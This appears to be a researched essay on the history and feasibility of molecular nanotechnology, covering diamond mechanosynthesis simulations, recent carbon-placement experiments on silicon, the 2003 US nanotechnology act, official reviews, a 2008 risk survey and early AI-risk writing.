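The collaboration's best-known design was a tool that places a pair of carbon atoms, called a dimer, on a diamond surface. *"Diamondoid bacteria" nanobots* (2023), a review by a computational physicist who writes as titotal, discusses a 2004 paper on the tool by Freitas, Merkle and two colleagues. The tool's body is a set of fused cages, each a tiny fragment of diamond. Germanium or silicon atoms replace two of the corner carbons, and the dimer is attached to them. Germanium bonds to carbon more weakly than carbon does,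 so it should release the dimer more easily.

The paper gives energies in electronvolts (eV). A single bond between two carbon atoms takes about 3.6 eV to break, while heat at room temperature supplies only about 0.026 eV at a time. The calculated sequence runs as follows:

1. The loaded tool is stable on its own, and its tip wanders by less than the length of a chemical bond.
2. The machine lowers the tool until the dimer bonds to the diamond while still attached to the tool. The energy falls by about 3 eV, so this step needs no help.
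3. The machine pulls the tool away, which takes about 5 eV. Heat could never supply this, but a machine can. Spread over 0.2 nanometres, it amounts to an average pull of about 4 billionths of a newton, which a scanning probe microscope can manage.
4. The dimer either stays on the diamond or comes away with the tool.

The last step is difficult because pulling strains the bonds on both sides of the dimer, and tearing it off the diamond takes less energy than leaving it there. When the researchers simulated the moving atoms, the germanium tool failed four times in five and the silicon tool failed every time. They thought a one-in-five success rate was too low for manufacturing but enough for a proof of concept.

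A later paper from the collaboration used a more advanced simulation and found that the germanium tool left the dimer behind every time. titotal thought it unlikely that the atoms would always end up in the higher-energy arrangement, but admitted to not knowing enough about how such simulations handle mechanical force. The result is possible in principle, because when a machine pulls on two bonds in a row, the one that can bear less force breaks, and that need not be the one that takes less energy to break. But two simulations of the same tool had given nearly opposite results, and only an experiment could determine which was right.

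The 2004 paper also found that two tools meeting head-on would fuse, and that a loaded tool touching the side of another would pull hydrogen atoms off it and become useless. A laboratory can avoid both problems by keeping the tools apart, but a nanofactory would have to pack enormous numbers of them close together.

By September 2007 the collaboration had calculated a full set of nine tools and 65 reaction sequences for building diamond and graphene, making the tools themselves and reloading each tool after use. A factory that copies itself must be able to do all of this. The group checked the side reactions it thought plausible, but it had not yet tried any of the reactions in a laboratory.

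### Ten months on diamond

Philip Moriarty, the Nottingham physicist who later faulted both Smalley's chemistry and the breadth of the advocates' claims, at first criticized the project. In a 2004 debate with Chris Phoenix, he called even the dimer reaction "practically near-impossible". The plan needed one tool to strip hydrogen from another, and he asked how an experimenter would locate one tool with the other. His own group pushed football-shaped carbon molecules around on silicon at room temperature, and he had lost count of the experiments that ended when a molecule stuck permanently to the tip. He still thought the research worth doing, and his correspondence with Freitas and Merkle led him to join the project, where he ran its only experimental team.

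The Nanofactory Collaboration (2008) announced that Moriarty had won £1.53 million over five years from Britain's Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council to attempt the first experiments on diamond. Moriarty told titotal that after ten months his group had a few blurred images of a diamond surface and no reactions. They needed an atomic force microscope, which senses the surface through the forces on its tip, because they wanted to drive reactions by force. Moriarty knew of one other group that had imaged single atoms on diamond with such a microscope.

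The difficulty was preparing the tip and the sample. On silicon, an experimenter who blunts the tip can restore it with a voltage pulse or by pressing it into the surface, which coats it with silicon. Diamond is too hard for this, so the group had to move the tip to a metal sample, repair it there and move it back. Preparing a clean, flat silicon surface takes little more than heating it to about 1,200°C, while preparing a good diamond surface takes far more work. None of the collaboration's calculations had covered tip repair or surface preparation.

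The group switched to silicon after about a year. Atoms on one common silicon surface pair up, and each pair tilts like a seesaw. Moriarty's team learned to flip the tilt by pressing with the tip, so that a pair works as a tiny mechanical switch. Foresight Institute's *Mechanical manipulation of silicon dimers on a silicon surface* publicised the result on video. This was chemistry by mechanical force, but it added no atoms. In January 2015, Moriarty, Jarvis and colleagues asked the same funding council for money to build a three-dimensional nanoparticle one atom at a time, which they called "exceptionally challenging" in *Mechanochemistry at the Single Bond Limit*. In 2023 Moriarty told titotal that nobody had yet assembled even a rudimentary three-dimensional structure with scanning probes.

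titotal found hardly any mention of diamond mechanosynthesis in the scientific literature after 2013, and judged the field "fairly dead".

### Successes by other methods

Other groups built things from single atoms and molecules during these years, though none of their methods amounts to a molecular assembler. In 1990, Donald Eigler and Erhard Schweizer reported spelling "IBM" with 35 xenon atoms on nickel. They slid weakly held atoms sideways at a few degrees above absolute zero and made no strong bonds. In 2003, the year of Smalley's last letters, Noriaki Oyabu and colleagues in Japan used the tip of an atomic force microscope to pull a single atom out of a silicon surface and put one back in the same place. That experiment broke and made strong bonds by force alone, but it worked on one element, at very low temperature, and added no net atoms to the surface.

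Chemists at the University of Manchester later made a molecule with a swinging arm that picks up a small cargo molecule on one side and releases it on the other. Changes in acidity and other chemical inputs drive each step. The arm can both grip its load and let go of it when required, which Smalley doubted any molecular finger could do. But chemists have to add the chemicals by hand for each stage, every copy of the molecule in the flask does the same thing, and the arm moves its cargo but doesn't build anything from it.

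DNA origami has produced the most elaborate objects. Researchers choose DNA strands whose sequences make them stick to each other in a planned pattern, then let random motion in water bring the strands together so they fold into shape. They have made spheres, cubes, flasks and a device that attacked tumours in mice. The method makes huge numbers of identical objects cheaply, but the objects are soft and have to stay in conditions that suit DNA.

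### Carbon on silicon

Papers on diamond mechanosynthesis had become rare partly because the work had moved into a company. Damian Allis, one of the theorists, writes in a blog post that he and his colleagues filed "lots of" patent applications instead of submitting to journals. A biographical note in *Frontiers of Longevity Science* says that in 2008 he joined Nanofactory Corporation along with two of the most prominent advocates of diamondoid nanotechnology. The Canadian Bank Note Company bought the firm in 2017, and it became CBN Nano Technologies in Ottawa. Its first experimental paper, *Molecular Tools for Non-Planar Surface Chemistry* (Huff, Blue and colleagues, August 2025), described tool molecules that stand on a silicon surface and, once activated, hold up a single carbon atom with two hydrogens.

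A scanning tunnelling microscope normally moves a sharp metal needle over a flat sample and measures the current between them. Nobody knows exactly which atoms sit at the end of the needle, which makes its chemistry hard to repeat. *Inverted-Mode Scanning Tunneling Microscopy for Atomically Precise Fabrication* (Barrera, Thanabalasingam and colleagues, December 2025) describes a way around this problem. The moving part is a silicon pyramid with a flat top tens of nanometres across, and the sharp points are tall molecules standing on the sample below. As the pyramid passes over, each molecule produces an image of the flat top, so the experimenter can see where building will happen. Heating restores the top to a clean crystal, and the team did this at least a dozen times with one chip.

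The tall molecules are also the tools. Each has a diamond-like cage containing one germanium atom, three legs that grip the silicon, and a pair of carbon atoms on top capped with an iodine atom. A voltage removes the iodine and leaves a highly reactive carbon. The experimenter lines this up with a chosen atom on the pyramid, turns the voltage off and brings the two together in small steps until they react. In the first test, the tool pulled a single hydrogen atom off the silicon in 27 of 28 trials. A likely reason, based on calculations, is that the hydrogen ends up about 2 eV lower in energy on the carbon than on the silicon, and the barrier of about 1.2 eV that blocks the transfer at a distance disappears as the two approach. The method also largely answers Moriarty's question from 2004, because an experimenter can find the tool by its image and move to a fresh one when the first is spent.

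Cowie and colleagues then used these tools to place pairs of carbon atoms in their experiments of May 2026, with 84 to 97 per cent success. They began with silicon covered in hydrogen, which makes it unreactive, and removed two hydrogens wherever they wanted carbon to bond. They placed nine pairs to form an X-shaped pattern of 18 carbon atoms. They also put a second pair on top of one already in place, making a chain of four carbons that extended the structure upwards. Their most complicated sequence used four steps to make two such chains side by side. Multiplying the success rates of the four steps gives about a 70 per cent chance of finishing it without a mistake.

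Much of the difference in results came from how the surface was prepared. On bare silicon, where every atom is reactive, Blue and colleagues could not control where the carbon settled, and mostly had to stop after five or fewer operations. Their separate tool for removing silicon did better, cutting an L-shaped pit about ten atoms in size at 77 degrees above absolute zero. It could also pick off a loose silicon atom that ended up on the surface by accident, a simple form of the error correction Smalley had asked about.

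These results make titotal's verdict that the field was nearly dead out of date, and they show that a tool can release a pair of carbon atoms at a chosen spot. *Mechanosynthesis*, an overview of the experiments, notes that Freitas and Merkle are co-authors of the three main papers. However, the surface was silicon, and the company's tools differ from the one simulated in 2004, which held its carbon pair by both ends. Each tool also works only once, and the experimenter then moves on to another molecule that chemists made in a flask, so nothing yet matches the 2007 plan for tools that reload and rebuild each other. A microscope that fills part of a room does the positioning, a job Drexler's arm would do with 4 million atoms.

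All the authors work or have worked for a company that hopes to sell the technology and keeps the underlying data proprietary. Another laboratory would have to repeat the experiments to check them, starting with making the molecules.

### The collaboration's timetable

Freitas and Merkle had expected to make much more progress by now. The Kurzweil Library's *Mechanosynthesis toolset is important new step toward the nanofactory* quotes Freitas saying that bacterium-sized medical robots could eliminate cancer by 2030. titotal reproduces the collaboration's timetable, which called for finishing the first three stages by 2023.

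| Stage | Collaboration's date | Published results by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Mechanosynthesis of diamond | By 2023 | Carbon placed on silicon, in 2026 |
| Programmed assembly of complex structures | By 2023 | Patterns of up to 18 carbon atoms |
| Many production lines at once | By 2023 | One tool at a time |
| Commercial nanofactory | 2030 | A written research plan |

The research plan is a document that Freitas and Merkle, in *Nanofactory Roadmap*, date to 2008 and published only in 2025.

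The timetable assumed funding that the collaboration never received. It wanted between $1 million and $5 million a year, but valued the time and equipment it had at about $0.2 million a year from 2001 to 2007 and $0.8 million a year from 2008 to 2010. Most of the increase came from Moriarty's grant. Poor funding explains some of the delay, and progress came after a company and the Canadian government paid for a large team. The May 2026 paper has 47 authors. Even so, eight years passed between the takeover in 2017 and the first experimental paper. Drexler and Jones disagreed about whether the field was held back by a lack of agreement and organisation or by the difficulty of the science, and this history gives each of them some support.

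### The protein route

In 1981, and again in his 2003 letter to Smalley, Drexler proposed starting with molecules that assemble themselves in water rather than with diamond tools. Work on self-assembling molecules has advanced much further than the rest of his plan.

Google DeepMind's program AlphaFold 2 largely removed the original obstacle of predicting how a single protein folds. In a blind test in 2020, its median error in the position of a protein's backbone was about 0.1 nanometres, less than the width of an atom. DeepMind had trained it on the shapes of well over 100,000 proteins that biologists had measured over several decades.

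Protein design reverses structure prediction, starting with a wanted shape and finding a sequence that will fold into it. David Baker's group at the University of Washington published Top7, a protein with a fold not known in nature, on 21 November 2003, ten days before *Chemical & Engineering News* printed the Smalley–Drexler letters. Top7 supported Drexler's 1981 argument that design did not have to wait for prediction. By 2023 the group's program RFdiffusion could design proteins to bind to a chosen target, and 19 per cent of the designs the group tested did so. Baker shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry with Demis Hassabis and John Jumper of Google DeepMind.

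A success rate of 19 per cent is useful because laboratories can make and test many small proteins at once. If each design has that chance of success, a batch of ten has about an 88 per cent chance of containing at least one that works.

A binding protein, which grips one molecule and stays attached, is still a long way from a machine that builds. A building machine would also have to hold the molecule at the right angle to react, bring it to a chosen point on a workpiece, release it once it has bonded, and repeat this with a different molecule on command. Baker's group has produced some of these functions separately. Its designed enzymes can break a particular kind of chemical bond, and its designed rings fit around designed axles, though no motor turns them. Nobody has combined such parts into a protein machine that positions reactive molecules under program control.

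The machine would then have to make something stiffer than itself. titotal asked how a protein robot would stop two diamond tools from sticking together, and why anyone would use a wobbly biological arm to hold a tool that a computer-controlled microscope could hold steadily. The microscope is steadier, but it works on one site at a time. Bacteria can make protein machines in enormous numbers, so the protein route might solve the problem of scale, which the Ottawa experiments have not addressed. A commenter on titotal's review worried that much of the advantage of diamond machinery comes from its stiffness, and that without it designers would probably end up with something close to ordinary biology, where parts drift into place, steps often fail and the system needs constant repair.

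Observers who take assemblers seriously still tend to favour building them with proteins. *Drexler's Nanotech Software* (2024), a blog post by an investor who once hoped to help develop the technology, reports that a prediction market gave a 51 per cent chance that the first assembler would come by a protein-based path, with no other path above 13 per cent. The post explains that the tools for building with proteins mostly work already, while there is no clear way to develop the tools that diamond designs need. It also reviews Drexler's design program, which supported only diamond designs when he launched it in 2024.

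### Two readings of slow progress

titotal guessed that at the current rate of research a nanofactory was at least 60 years away, if it could be built at all. A commenter accepted most of the review but thought it missed the main question. It had shown that ordinary human science would not get there soon, while the AI risk argument depends on whether a million cooperating superintelligences could get there within a few years. The two then traded estimates.

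| Claim | Commenter | titotal |
|---|---|---|
| A diamondoid nanofactory is possible in principle | About 80% | 0 to 10% |
| Some self-replicating machine that outdoes living things is possible, in any material | 95% | Above 95% |
| A million superintelligences would build something like a powerful nanofactory within a few years | About 50% | Probably not |
| They would build it from diamondoid | About 5% | No figure |

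The commenter and titotal both put the chance of some machine that outdoes life at over 90 per cent. The commenter meant a factory far more general and programmable than any organism, while titotal meant something more impressive than bacteria and viruses and had "no idea" how much more impressive it could be. The commenter also gave diamond only a small chance of being the material, so Moriarty's failure on diamond hardly affects the commenter's forecast. Neither gave a calculation for their numbers. The commenter called the 50 per cent a wild guess and suspected that titotal was guessing too.

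The commenter's main argument was that someone in 1600 could have dismissed cars, aircraft and thinking machines because no craftsman of the time could see how to build them, yet all became possible once research capacity grew enormously. titotal answered that a sceptic who said in 1600 that these things were at least a century away would have been right, and that for every invention that worked, a hundred proved too expensive or didn't work at all. The commenter replied that the same sceptic, judging from the slow progress of the day, would have said they were thousands of years away.

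The commenter is right that a stalled field shows that a problem is hard, not that it is impossible, particularly when the field ran for a decade on less than a million dollars a year. But the examples from 1600 are all inventions that succeeded, which makes success look more typical than it was. The Ottawa experiments should raise titotal's figure for diamondoid, since the review had cited the failure to place even one pair of carbon atoms on a surface as a sign of how hard the whole project was. The increase should be modest, because titotal considered the steps from 18 atoms to a factory the hardest.

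In titotal's view, the need for experiments would limit a superintelligence. If it relied on people in laboratories, it would move at their pace, and to do without them it would first need an automated laboratory, which would probably take years to build. The commenter thought people could follow the AI's instructions and that such a laboratory might take a year or two. Much of their disagreement is therefore about how many experiments an AI could replace with thought and simulation.

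### What simulation can settle

A simulation can show that a proposed tool holds together, that a reaction runs downhill in energy, and that a particular side reaction is likely to spoil it. Simulating a molecule takes less work than making it, so designers can discard most bad ideas early. Simulations are worse at predicting which of two similar outcomes will happen, because chemists can solve the equations for the electrons exactly only for the smallest systems. With the common approximation, density functional theory, computing time grows roughly with the cube of the number of electrons, so doubling the system multiplies the time by about eight. With the method chemists trust most for accuracy, it grows with the seventh power, so doubling the system multiplies the time by 128.

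Energies calculated with the less computationally demanding method are often off by 0.1 eV or more. At room temperature, an error of that size in a reaction's energy barrier changes the predicted speed by a factor of nearly 50. That difference can determine whether a tool that must work millions of times in a row is usable.

In the experiments on silicon, for example, the tool leaves its carbon pair behind only if the bond between carbon and germanium breaks before the bond between carbon and silicon. Cowie and colleagues calculated the strength of each bond in small model molecules and got 5.20 eV for germanium and 5.14 eV for silicon. Those figures suggest that the two outcomes are almost equally likely, with failure slightly favoured. In the laboratory, the germanium bond nearly always broke first. A fuller simulation of the whole tool and surface in motion did give the right product,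 but the researchers already knew the experimental result.

An AI could learn better approximations from data, as AlphaFold did for proteins. But AlphaFold learned from a large number of measured structures, and the May 2026 paper on placing carbon reports only 351 attempted reactions. An AI trained on simulated reactions would also learn the simulations' errors. A very capable AI might still need far less data than AlphaFold if it kept to a few materials where the approximations work well and chose each experiment to rule out as many possibilities as it could. How much less depends on the chemistry as well as the AI, and nobody has measured it.

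A simulation contains only the atoms that its author puts in, so Moriarty could not have learned from one that he would spend months repairing tips. He expected machine learning to help with this sort of work, including preparing tips and positioning single molecules, and it has begun to. AZoNano's *Scientists Train AI to Build Custom Quantum Materials Atom by Atom* (2026) reported in September that researchers at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee have developed an AI system that manipulates individual molecules to build materials with atomic precision. A system like that could run such experiments through the night, but chemists would still have to make the tool molecules first.

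## Official reviews, funding decisions and expert surveys

The diamond experiments stalled during a boom in nanotechnology spending. The United States government put about $20.9 billion into the field between fiscal years 2001 and 2015, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The National Nanotechnology Initiative*. The Nanofactory Collaboration valued all the time and equipment it had from 2001 to 2010 at about $3.8 million.

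The federal government funded the National Nanotechnology Initiative, a programme Smalley had helped to secure in 2000. The initiative's scope was wide enough to include Drexler's assemblers. A 2003 House bill defined nanotechnology as science and engineering aimed at creating materials, devices and systems at the atomic and molecular level. Whether assemblers received funding depended on how officials and scientists judged them.

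### Smalley's remarks in an official report

The National Science Foundation held a workshop on how nanotechnology might affect society in September 2000, according to the National Nanotechnology Initiative, which held a second one in 2003. Foresight Institute's *Richard Smalley derides concept of nanobots* reprints the statement Smalley contributed to the published report. He praised the new nanotechnology programme as the best hope of relieving human suffering, and thought it could draw young people into science as nothing had since Sputnik. He called the fear of self-replicating nanobots "an impossible, childish fantasy". He gave no chemical argument for this, and said only that assembling complex molecules is far more subtle than the dreamers appreciate.

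An official publication therefore carried Smalley's verdict before he set out the finger objections in *Scientific American*. He was open about his motive, urging readers not to let this "fuzzy-minded nightmare dream" scare them away from nanotechnology and asking for the programme to go forward. This motive explains why he raised the subject in a statement about funding, but it doesn't make him wrong about the chemistry.

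### How a feasibility study changed its subject

In February 2003 Representatives Sherwood Boehlert and Mike Honda introduced a bill to put the programme into law. Congress was still listening to Drexler's supporters at that point. The House Committee on Science (2003) report on the bill lists four witnesses at an April hearing, including the president of the Foresight Institute and Ray Kurzweil, identified as the author of *The Age of Intelligent Machines*. The committee wanted research on the ethical questions that "molecular assembly technologies" might raise. On 1 May it adopted, by voice vote, an amendment from Representative David Wu that required a feasibility study. The House passed the bill on 7 May by 405 votes to 19, according to a summary by the National Institutes of Health.

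The U.S. House of Representatives' *Nanotechnology Research and Development Act of 2003* (2003) included the study under the heading "Study on molecular manufacturing", the name Drexler's side then used for molecular nanotechnology. The National Academy of Sciences would have had three years to describe the state of the technology, identify the main barriers, review relevant research and seek a consensus on feasibility. If the technology was found feasible, the Academy would also have had to estimate when commercial production might begin and recommend a research agenda. The bill did not define molecular manufacturing, but the next clause ordered a safety study covering self-replicating machines, which left little doubt about the subject.

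President Bush signed the final law on 3 December 2003, two days after *Chemical & Engineering News* printed the Smalley–Drexler letters. The *21st Century Nanotechnology Research and Development Act* (2003) defines the subject of the study as "the technical feasibility of molecular self-assembly" for making materials and devices at the molecular scale. Chemists had been using self-assembly, the process behind DNA origami, for years. The final law no longer included the four tasks, the date or the research agenda. It authorised about $3.7 billion over four years for five agencies and reserved none of it for molecular manufacturing.

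The act still ordered a study of whether the country needed safety standards for self-replicating machines and for their release into nature, but Congress did not ask whether anyone could build such machines, which Drexler had described. The act also required the programme to consider the use of nanotechnology in developing artificial intelligence "which exceeds human capacity".

Tim Harper and Paul Holister, who wrote the industry newsletter *TNT Weekly*, at first thought that the drafters had confused two similar terms. The journalist Howard Lovy disagreed, writing in NanoBot's *Nano's got a brand-new bag* (2003) that the language was "no error" and that people who understood nanotechnology had checked it carefully. He also took back his statement of a week earlier that supporters of molecular manufacturing had cause to celebrate. Harper and Holister agreed with him in their next issue,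 which the Foresight Institute's *TNT Weekly* (2003) reprints. They compared the new study to an inquiry into whether a sharp knife can sharpen a stick. A well-connected source had told them that nanotechnology was now in the hands of "businessmen, lobbyists and politicians" more than scientists.

The lobbyists were from the NanoBusiness Alliance, which represented companies selling nanoscale materials. Its president, Mark Modzelewski, mocked the idea that a "devious cabal" had removed the study. But according to The New Atlantis, a journal of technology and public affairs, another Alliance official had already admitted to a reporter that the group had approached Senator John McCain's staff to get it removed. Modzelewski's own explanation to *US News*, quoted in the Foresight Institute's *NanoBusiness Alliance spokesman attacks MNT*, was that neither the "legitimate scientific community"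 nor, in the end, Congress had any interest in "Drexler's futuristic sci-fi notions".

The New Atlantis essay sided with Drexler and reported the admission second-hand, without naming the official. It is fair evidence that the Alliance lobbied, but weaker evidence that the lobbying decided the matter. The two chambers also had a more routine reason to change the text, since they had to agree on a single version. The American Institute of Physics noted that the House bill contained the two studies, while the Senate bill set up two research centres instead. The final act has both centres and both studies. Merging the bills explains why the drafters reopened the text, but a simple merger would have kept the words "molecular manufacturing" or dropped the study, so somebody chose the new subject.

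Supporters protested, and Nanotechnology Now's *Molecular Nanotechnology* (2003) asked readers to lobby their representatives for a proper study. The New Atlantis argued that such a study could have settled whether to take Drexler seriously. That was optimistic, since the committee that did examine the question didn't settle it.

### The reviews of 2004 and 2006

In 2004 Britain's Royal Society and Royal Academy of Engineering published a joint report on nanotechnology that dismissed molecular manufacturing. Open Philanthropy quotes the report as finding "no evidence of the possibility of such nanoscale machines in the peer-reviewed literature", and no interest among mainstream scientists or industry in developing them. Only two pages of the report touched on the subject, citing the Drexler–Smalley correspondence, one paper by Drexler and Chris Phoenix, and the opinion of George Whitesides,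 who had criticised assemblers alongside Smalley in 2001.

This described the literature more than it assessed the physics. *Nanosystems* is a book, so a search of journals would not have found its main calculations. Open Philanthropy also thought the pages addressed the free-floating assemblers of 1986, and it could not tell whether the criticism applied to nanofactories.

The American review, the National Research Council's *A Matter of Size*, came two years later, in 2006. A committee of the council, the research arm of the national academies, carried out the study of "molecular self-assembly" that Congress had ordered. It held a workshop of experts in February 2005 and quickly concluded that self-assembly, taken literally, is feasible for both materials and devices, because manufacturers already make membranes, alloys and medical sensors by processes that amount to it.

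The committee then went beyond what the act required and considered the broader question of whether manufacturing systems could build complex, many-part objects with molecular precision. This was very close to the question that the drafters had removed. The committee had a technical reason to consider it. Simple self-assembly cannot correct its errors, so anything complicated needs a more controlled process, such as the one Drexler had proposed.

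The committee found no fundamental physical barrier to chip-making methods that work at the scale of single atoms. If chip-makers kept halving their smallest features every five years, they would reach that scale in about 40 years, around 2046. The committee was more cautious about Drexler's factories. It wrote that his arguments "make use of accepted scientific knowledge" and named no error in them, but found them hard to evaluate because experimenters had not demonstrated many of the key ideas. It placed the work outside both ordinary science, which looks for new knowledge, and ordinary engineering, which designs things that people can build almost immediately.

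It cited Konstantin Tsiolkovsky's 1903 paper on rockets and current studies of space elevators as comparisons. Tsiolkovsky's paper was right about half a century before anyone reached orbit, but nobody has built a space elevator.

The committee formally concluded that nobody could reliably predict the range of reactions such systems could perform, their error rates, their speed or their energy efficiency. Theorists could calculate how perfect and complex the products might be, but could not predict this with confidence. It also concluded that nobody could say which research would lead to systems that greatly outperform living things. The committee added that most nanoscale scientists and engineers thought it "too early to try to predict the ultimate capabilities of such systems".

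Set beside the House's original list, the review supplied more than the act required:

| Task in the House bill of May 2003 | What the 2006 review supplied |
|---|---|
| Current state of the technology | A survey of chip-making, scanning probes and engineered biology |
| Main barriers | Few experiments on the key ideas, tools that do not yet exist, and the difficulty of scaling up |
| Current and planned research | Examples of recent experiments and of chip processes in development |
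| Consensus on feasibility, with a date and a research agenda | No verdict, no date, and some groundwork for an agenda |

The committee recommended funding investigators who could produce "experimental demonstrations that link to abstract models and guide long-term vision". It also wanted closer contact between the scientific communities involved. Together they could, for example, look for useful directions that biochemists were not already pursuing, choose a few basic experiments critical to the long-term goal, and plan proof-of-principle studies that would be valuable even if the larger project failed. The committee pointed out that modelling a stable structure on a computer does not show how to build it, and that the existing arguments were not yet a research plan.

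The committee did not say, as Smalley had, that assemblers were impossible, and it recommended funding work on them. But it declined to accept Drexler's performance figures, which made up much of his case. The 2026 placement of carbon on silicon is the kind of demonstration the committee had in mind, though on a very small scale.

### What later reviewers found

Open Philanthropy published its findings in 2015 as a "shallow investigation". Nick Beckstead, who prepared the page, disclosed that he had worked with Drexler at Oxford. He also said the research leaned heavily on Drexler's perspective, because Drexler had done a large share of the work in the field. Even so, he found little consensus on whether the technology was feasible, how to develop it or when it might arrive. He knew of no generally accepted proof or refutation, and none of the five people he interviewed suggested the Smalley–Drexler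 letters had settled the question.

Among the interviewees, Phoenix agreed with Drexler that a focused, well-funded effort might produce a powerful version within a decade. Jones, Moriarty and Adam Marblestone, a neurotechnologist at MIT who advised Open Philanthropy, thought it was further off. The interviewees broadly agreed that a sudden leap would be very unlikely to surprise an observer who followed the field closely, unless somebody ran a secret crash programme.

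The page also reports that the federal nanotechnology budget for 2015 was more than $1.5 billion, none of it for a focused effort on atomically precise manufacturing. The Foresight Institute had an income of $814,135 in 2013, and the Institute for Molecular Manufacturing, which had published the rebuttal to Smalley in 2001, had $2,194. Jones, a sceptic, estimated that about $150 million over ten years would significantly enlarge the field, which is about $15 million a year, or 1 per cent of the federal nanotechnology budget.

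Congress had ordered the feasibility study only once, so later official reviewers had no duty to repeat it. The manufacturing chapter of the National Academies' *Triennial Review of the National Nanotechnology Initiative* (2016) draws on a 2007 government report that proposed building nanoscale structures into microscopic parts, and those into full-sized products, by combining self-assembly with top-down carving or printing. Like Drexler's plan, this approach builds large things from small parts, but it doesn't need a programmable arm that holds reactive molecules. The 2006 committee's verdict, that nobody could yet predict what machines like Drexler's would do, is still the most detailed official judgement in this group of documents. It predates the experiments in Ottawa by almost twenty years.

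### The 2008 survey of catastrophic risks

People who studied catastrophes kept taking the idea seriously after the official reviewers had set it aside. In July 2008, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom of the Future of Humanity Institute informally surveyed participants at a conference on global catastrophic risk in Oxford, asking for their best guess at the chance of various disasters before 2100. The figures below are the median answers from *Global Catastrophic Risks Survey* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008).

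| Cause of death before 2100 | At least 1 million dead | At least 1 billion dead | Human extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Molecular nanotechnology weapons | 25% | 10% | 5% |
| Superintelligent AI | 10% | 5% | 5% |
| All wars | 98% | 30% | 4% |
| Worst engineered pandemic | 30% | 10% | 2% |
| All nuclear wars | 30% | 10% | 1% |
| Worst nanotechnology accident | 5% | 1% | 0.5% |

Respondents rated nanotechnology weapons and superintelligent AI as the joint likeliest causes of extinction, and thought the weapons more likely than AI to kill a million or a billion people. They worried much less about accidents, including grey goo, than about deliberate use. Anyone who gave the weapons a 25 per cent chance of killing people by 2100 must have thought they were at least 25 per cent likely to exist by then. At least half of those who answered held that view, two years after the National Research Council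 had declined to make a prediction.

These numbers are weak evidence of scientific opinion. People at a conference on catastrophic risk are more likely than most scientists to believe in catastrophic technologies. The survey also asked about deaths and never directly about feasibility, so a chemist who thought assemblers were impossible would have had to write zero or leave the line blank. Sandberg and Bostrom left blank answers out of the medians and warned that some may have meant zero, which would make the published figures too high. They do not report the number of respondents or the response rate. They also advised taking the results "with a grain of salt", because people tend to give higher odds to dangers that are listed for them or come easily to mind.

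The survey is better evidence of a split between specialists in catastrophic risk and mainstream scientists. By 2008 the specialists were ranking nanotechnology beside AI as a risk, while in 2004 the Royal Society had found no interest in molecular assemblers among mainstream scientists.

### Whether Smalley caused the decline

In 2003 Drexler blamed Smalley's words for changing how people perceived his proposals. Several documents are consistent with this claim. Smalley had influence with the officials who ran the national programme, and had called nanobots a fantasy in one of its reports. The Royal Society cited his exchange with Drexler as one of its few sources on the subject. Modzelewski defended the change to the act by appealing to the opinion of legitimate scientists, and Smalley was the most famous scientist to have given one. The wording of the act also shows that somebody wanted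 the study to avoid Drexler's subject.

The evidence on that wording points to the NanoBusiness Alliance, though, not to Smalley. The New Atlantis criticised both men in the same essay and did not connect Smalley with the removal of the study. The companies had their own reasons to avoid being associated with assemblers, since their products had nothing to do with them and talk of them could only frighten customers and investors. *Nano Does D.C.* (Keiper, 2005) reports that the Alliance's speakers at a Capitol Hill press conference in February 2005 included the head of a firm that made nano-fabrics and a director from Lockheed Martin, who talked about lighter aircraft structures and better sensors.

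Politicians feared a public backlash against nanotechnology, and might have feared it even without Smalley. Senator George Allen told Keiper that the "biggest challenge" for nanotechnology was public perception of problems such as grey goo. He thought that if people listened to those warnings, research might face the kind of reaction that genetically modified food had met in Europe. Two years earlier, the House committee had pointed to the public debates over biotechnology. Michael Crichton's novel *Prey*, about a swarm of escaped nanomachines, had reached a much wider audience than any technical letter. The science writer Philip Ball complained in *Nanotechnology in fact and fiction* that if all people learn about nanotechnology is that it threatens to dissolve everyone into sludge, there is "a serious problem of misinformation". Smalley shared the fear and voiced it as a scientist, but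 Joy's essay had already spread it in April 2000.

Drexler's side also had no experiments to show, which is the reason the National Research Council gave for its caution in 2006. Its chapter cites Drexler's 1981 paper and his books *Engines of Creation* and *Nanosystems*, but nothing by Smalley. The committee's conclusion disappointed Drexler's supporters, but it did not rely on Smalley's finger objections.

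In *Reframing Superintelligence*, a talk about AI given in London, Drexler (2018) said that "for years, one couldn't talk about advanced AI," while one could talk about nanotechnology, and that "now it's the other way around." He did not say why. AI also had eminent critics, and for decades its advocates had disappointed people at least as badly as Drexler's supporters had. The situation changed because AI programs began to work, and in the same talk Drexler listed games and speech recognition among the tasks where they had overtaken people. The comparison suggests that a series of successful results can overcome criticism of an idea, and that molecular nanotechnology had no such results.

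Documents like these are good evidence of dates and of the reasons people gave, though Modzelewski had an interest in presenting a commercial preference as the judgement of science. They are much weaker evidence of what would have happened if Smalley had kept quiet. His articles, the companies' lobbying, the popular fear of grey goo and the lack of experiments all pushed in the same direction between 2000 and 2003, so the order of events can't separate their effects. A country where Smalley had no influence would make a useful comparison, but Britain doesn't qualify because the Royal Society relied partly on his letters.

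Despite the dismissals, a British research council funded Moriarty's attempt to build structures on diamond in 2008, four years after the Royal Society's report. He had proposed specific experiments, which reviewers could judge without first deciding who had won the argument of 2003. One grant is slim evidence, but it fits the view that Smalley made the idea disreputable sooner and more thoroughly than it would otherwise have been, and that it stayed disreputable mainly because nobody could demonstrate a working machine or even a working reaction on diamond.

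## Nanotechnology in AI risk writing from 1999 to 2014

Some writers on AI risk leaned heavily on molecular nanotechnology and others hardly at all. Three questions help to tell them apart:

- Does the writer use nanotechnology as an example of how an AI could gain physical power, or as a premise without which the argument fails?
- What source does the writer give for thinking it feasible?
- Does the writer answer Smalley, or any other critic?

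All three questions are about what people wrote, so a close reading can answer them, but it can't explain why people wrote what they did. A writer who never mentions Smalley may have thought that Drexler won the 2003 exchange, may never have read it, or may have had only a few pages.

### Nanotechnology as the danger, AI as the rescue

Eliezer Yudkowsky at first treated nanotechnology as the threat. In 1999, he guessed that it would arrive by 2010. Drexler had roughly estimated 2015 a few years earlier, and Yudkowsky suspected that progress had sped up since. He also wrote that a hundred kilobytes of information from the future could specify a protein that would build a device that gave people nanotechnology overnight. On that view, people lacked only a design, which a clever enough designer could supply. His later scenarios start from the same idea.

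Nobody had built an assembler by 2010, or by late 2026, which suggests that Yudkowsky began by greatly underestimating the work that remained.

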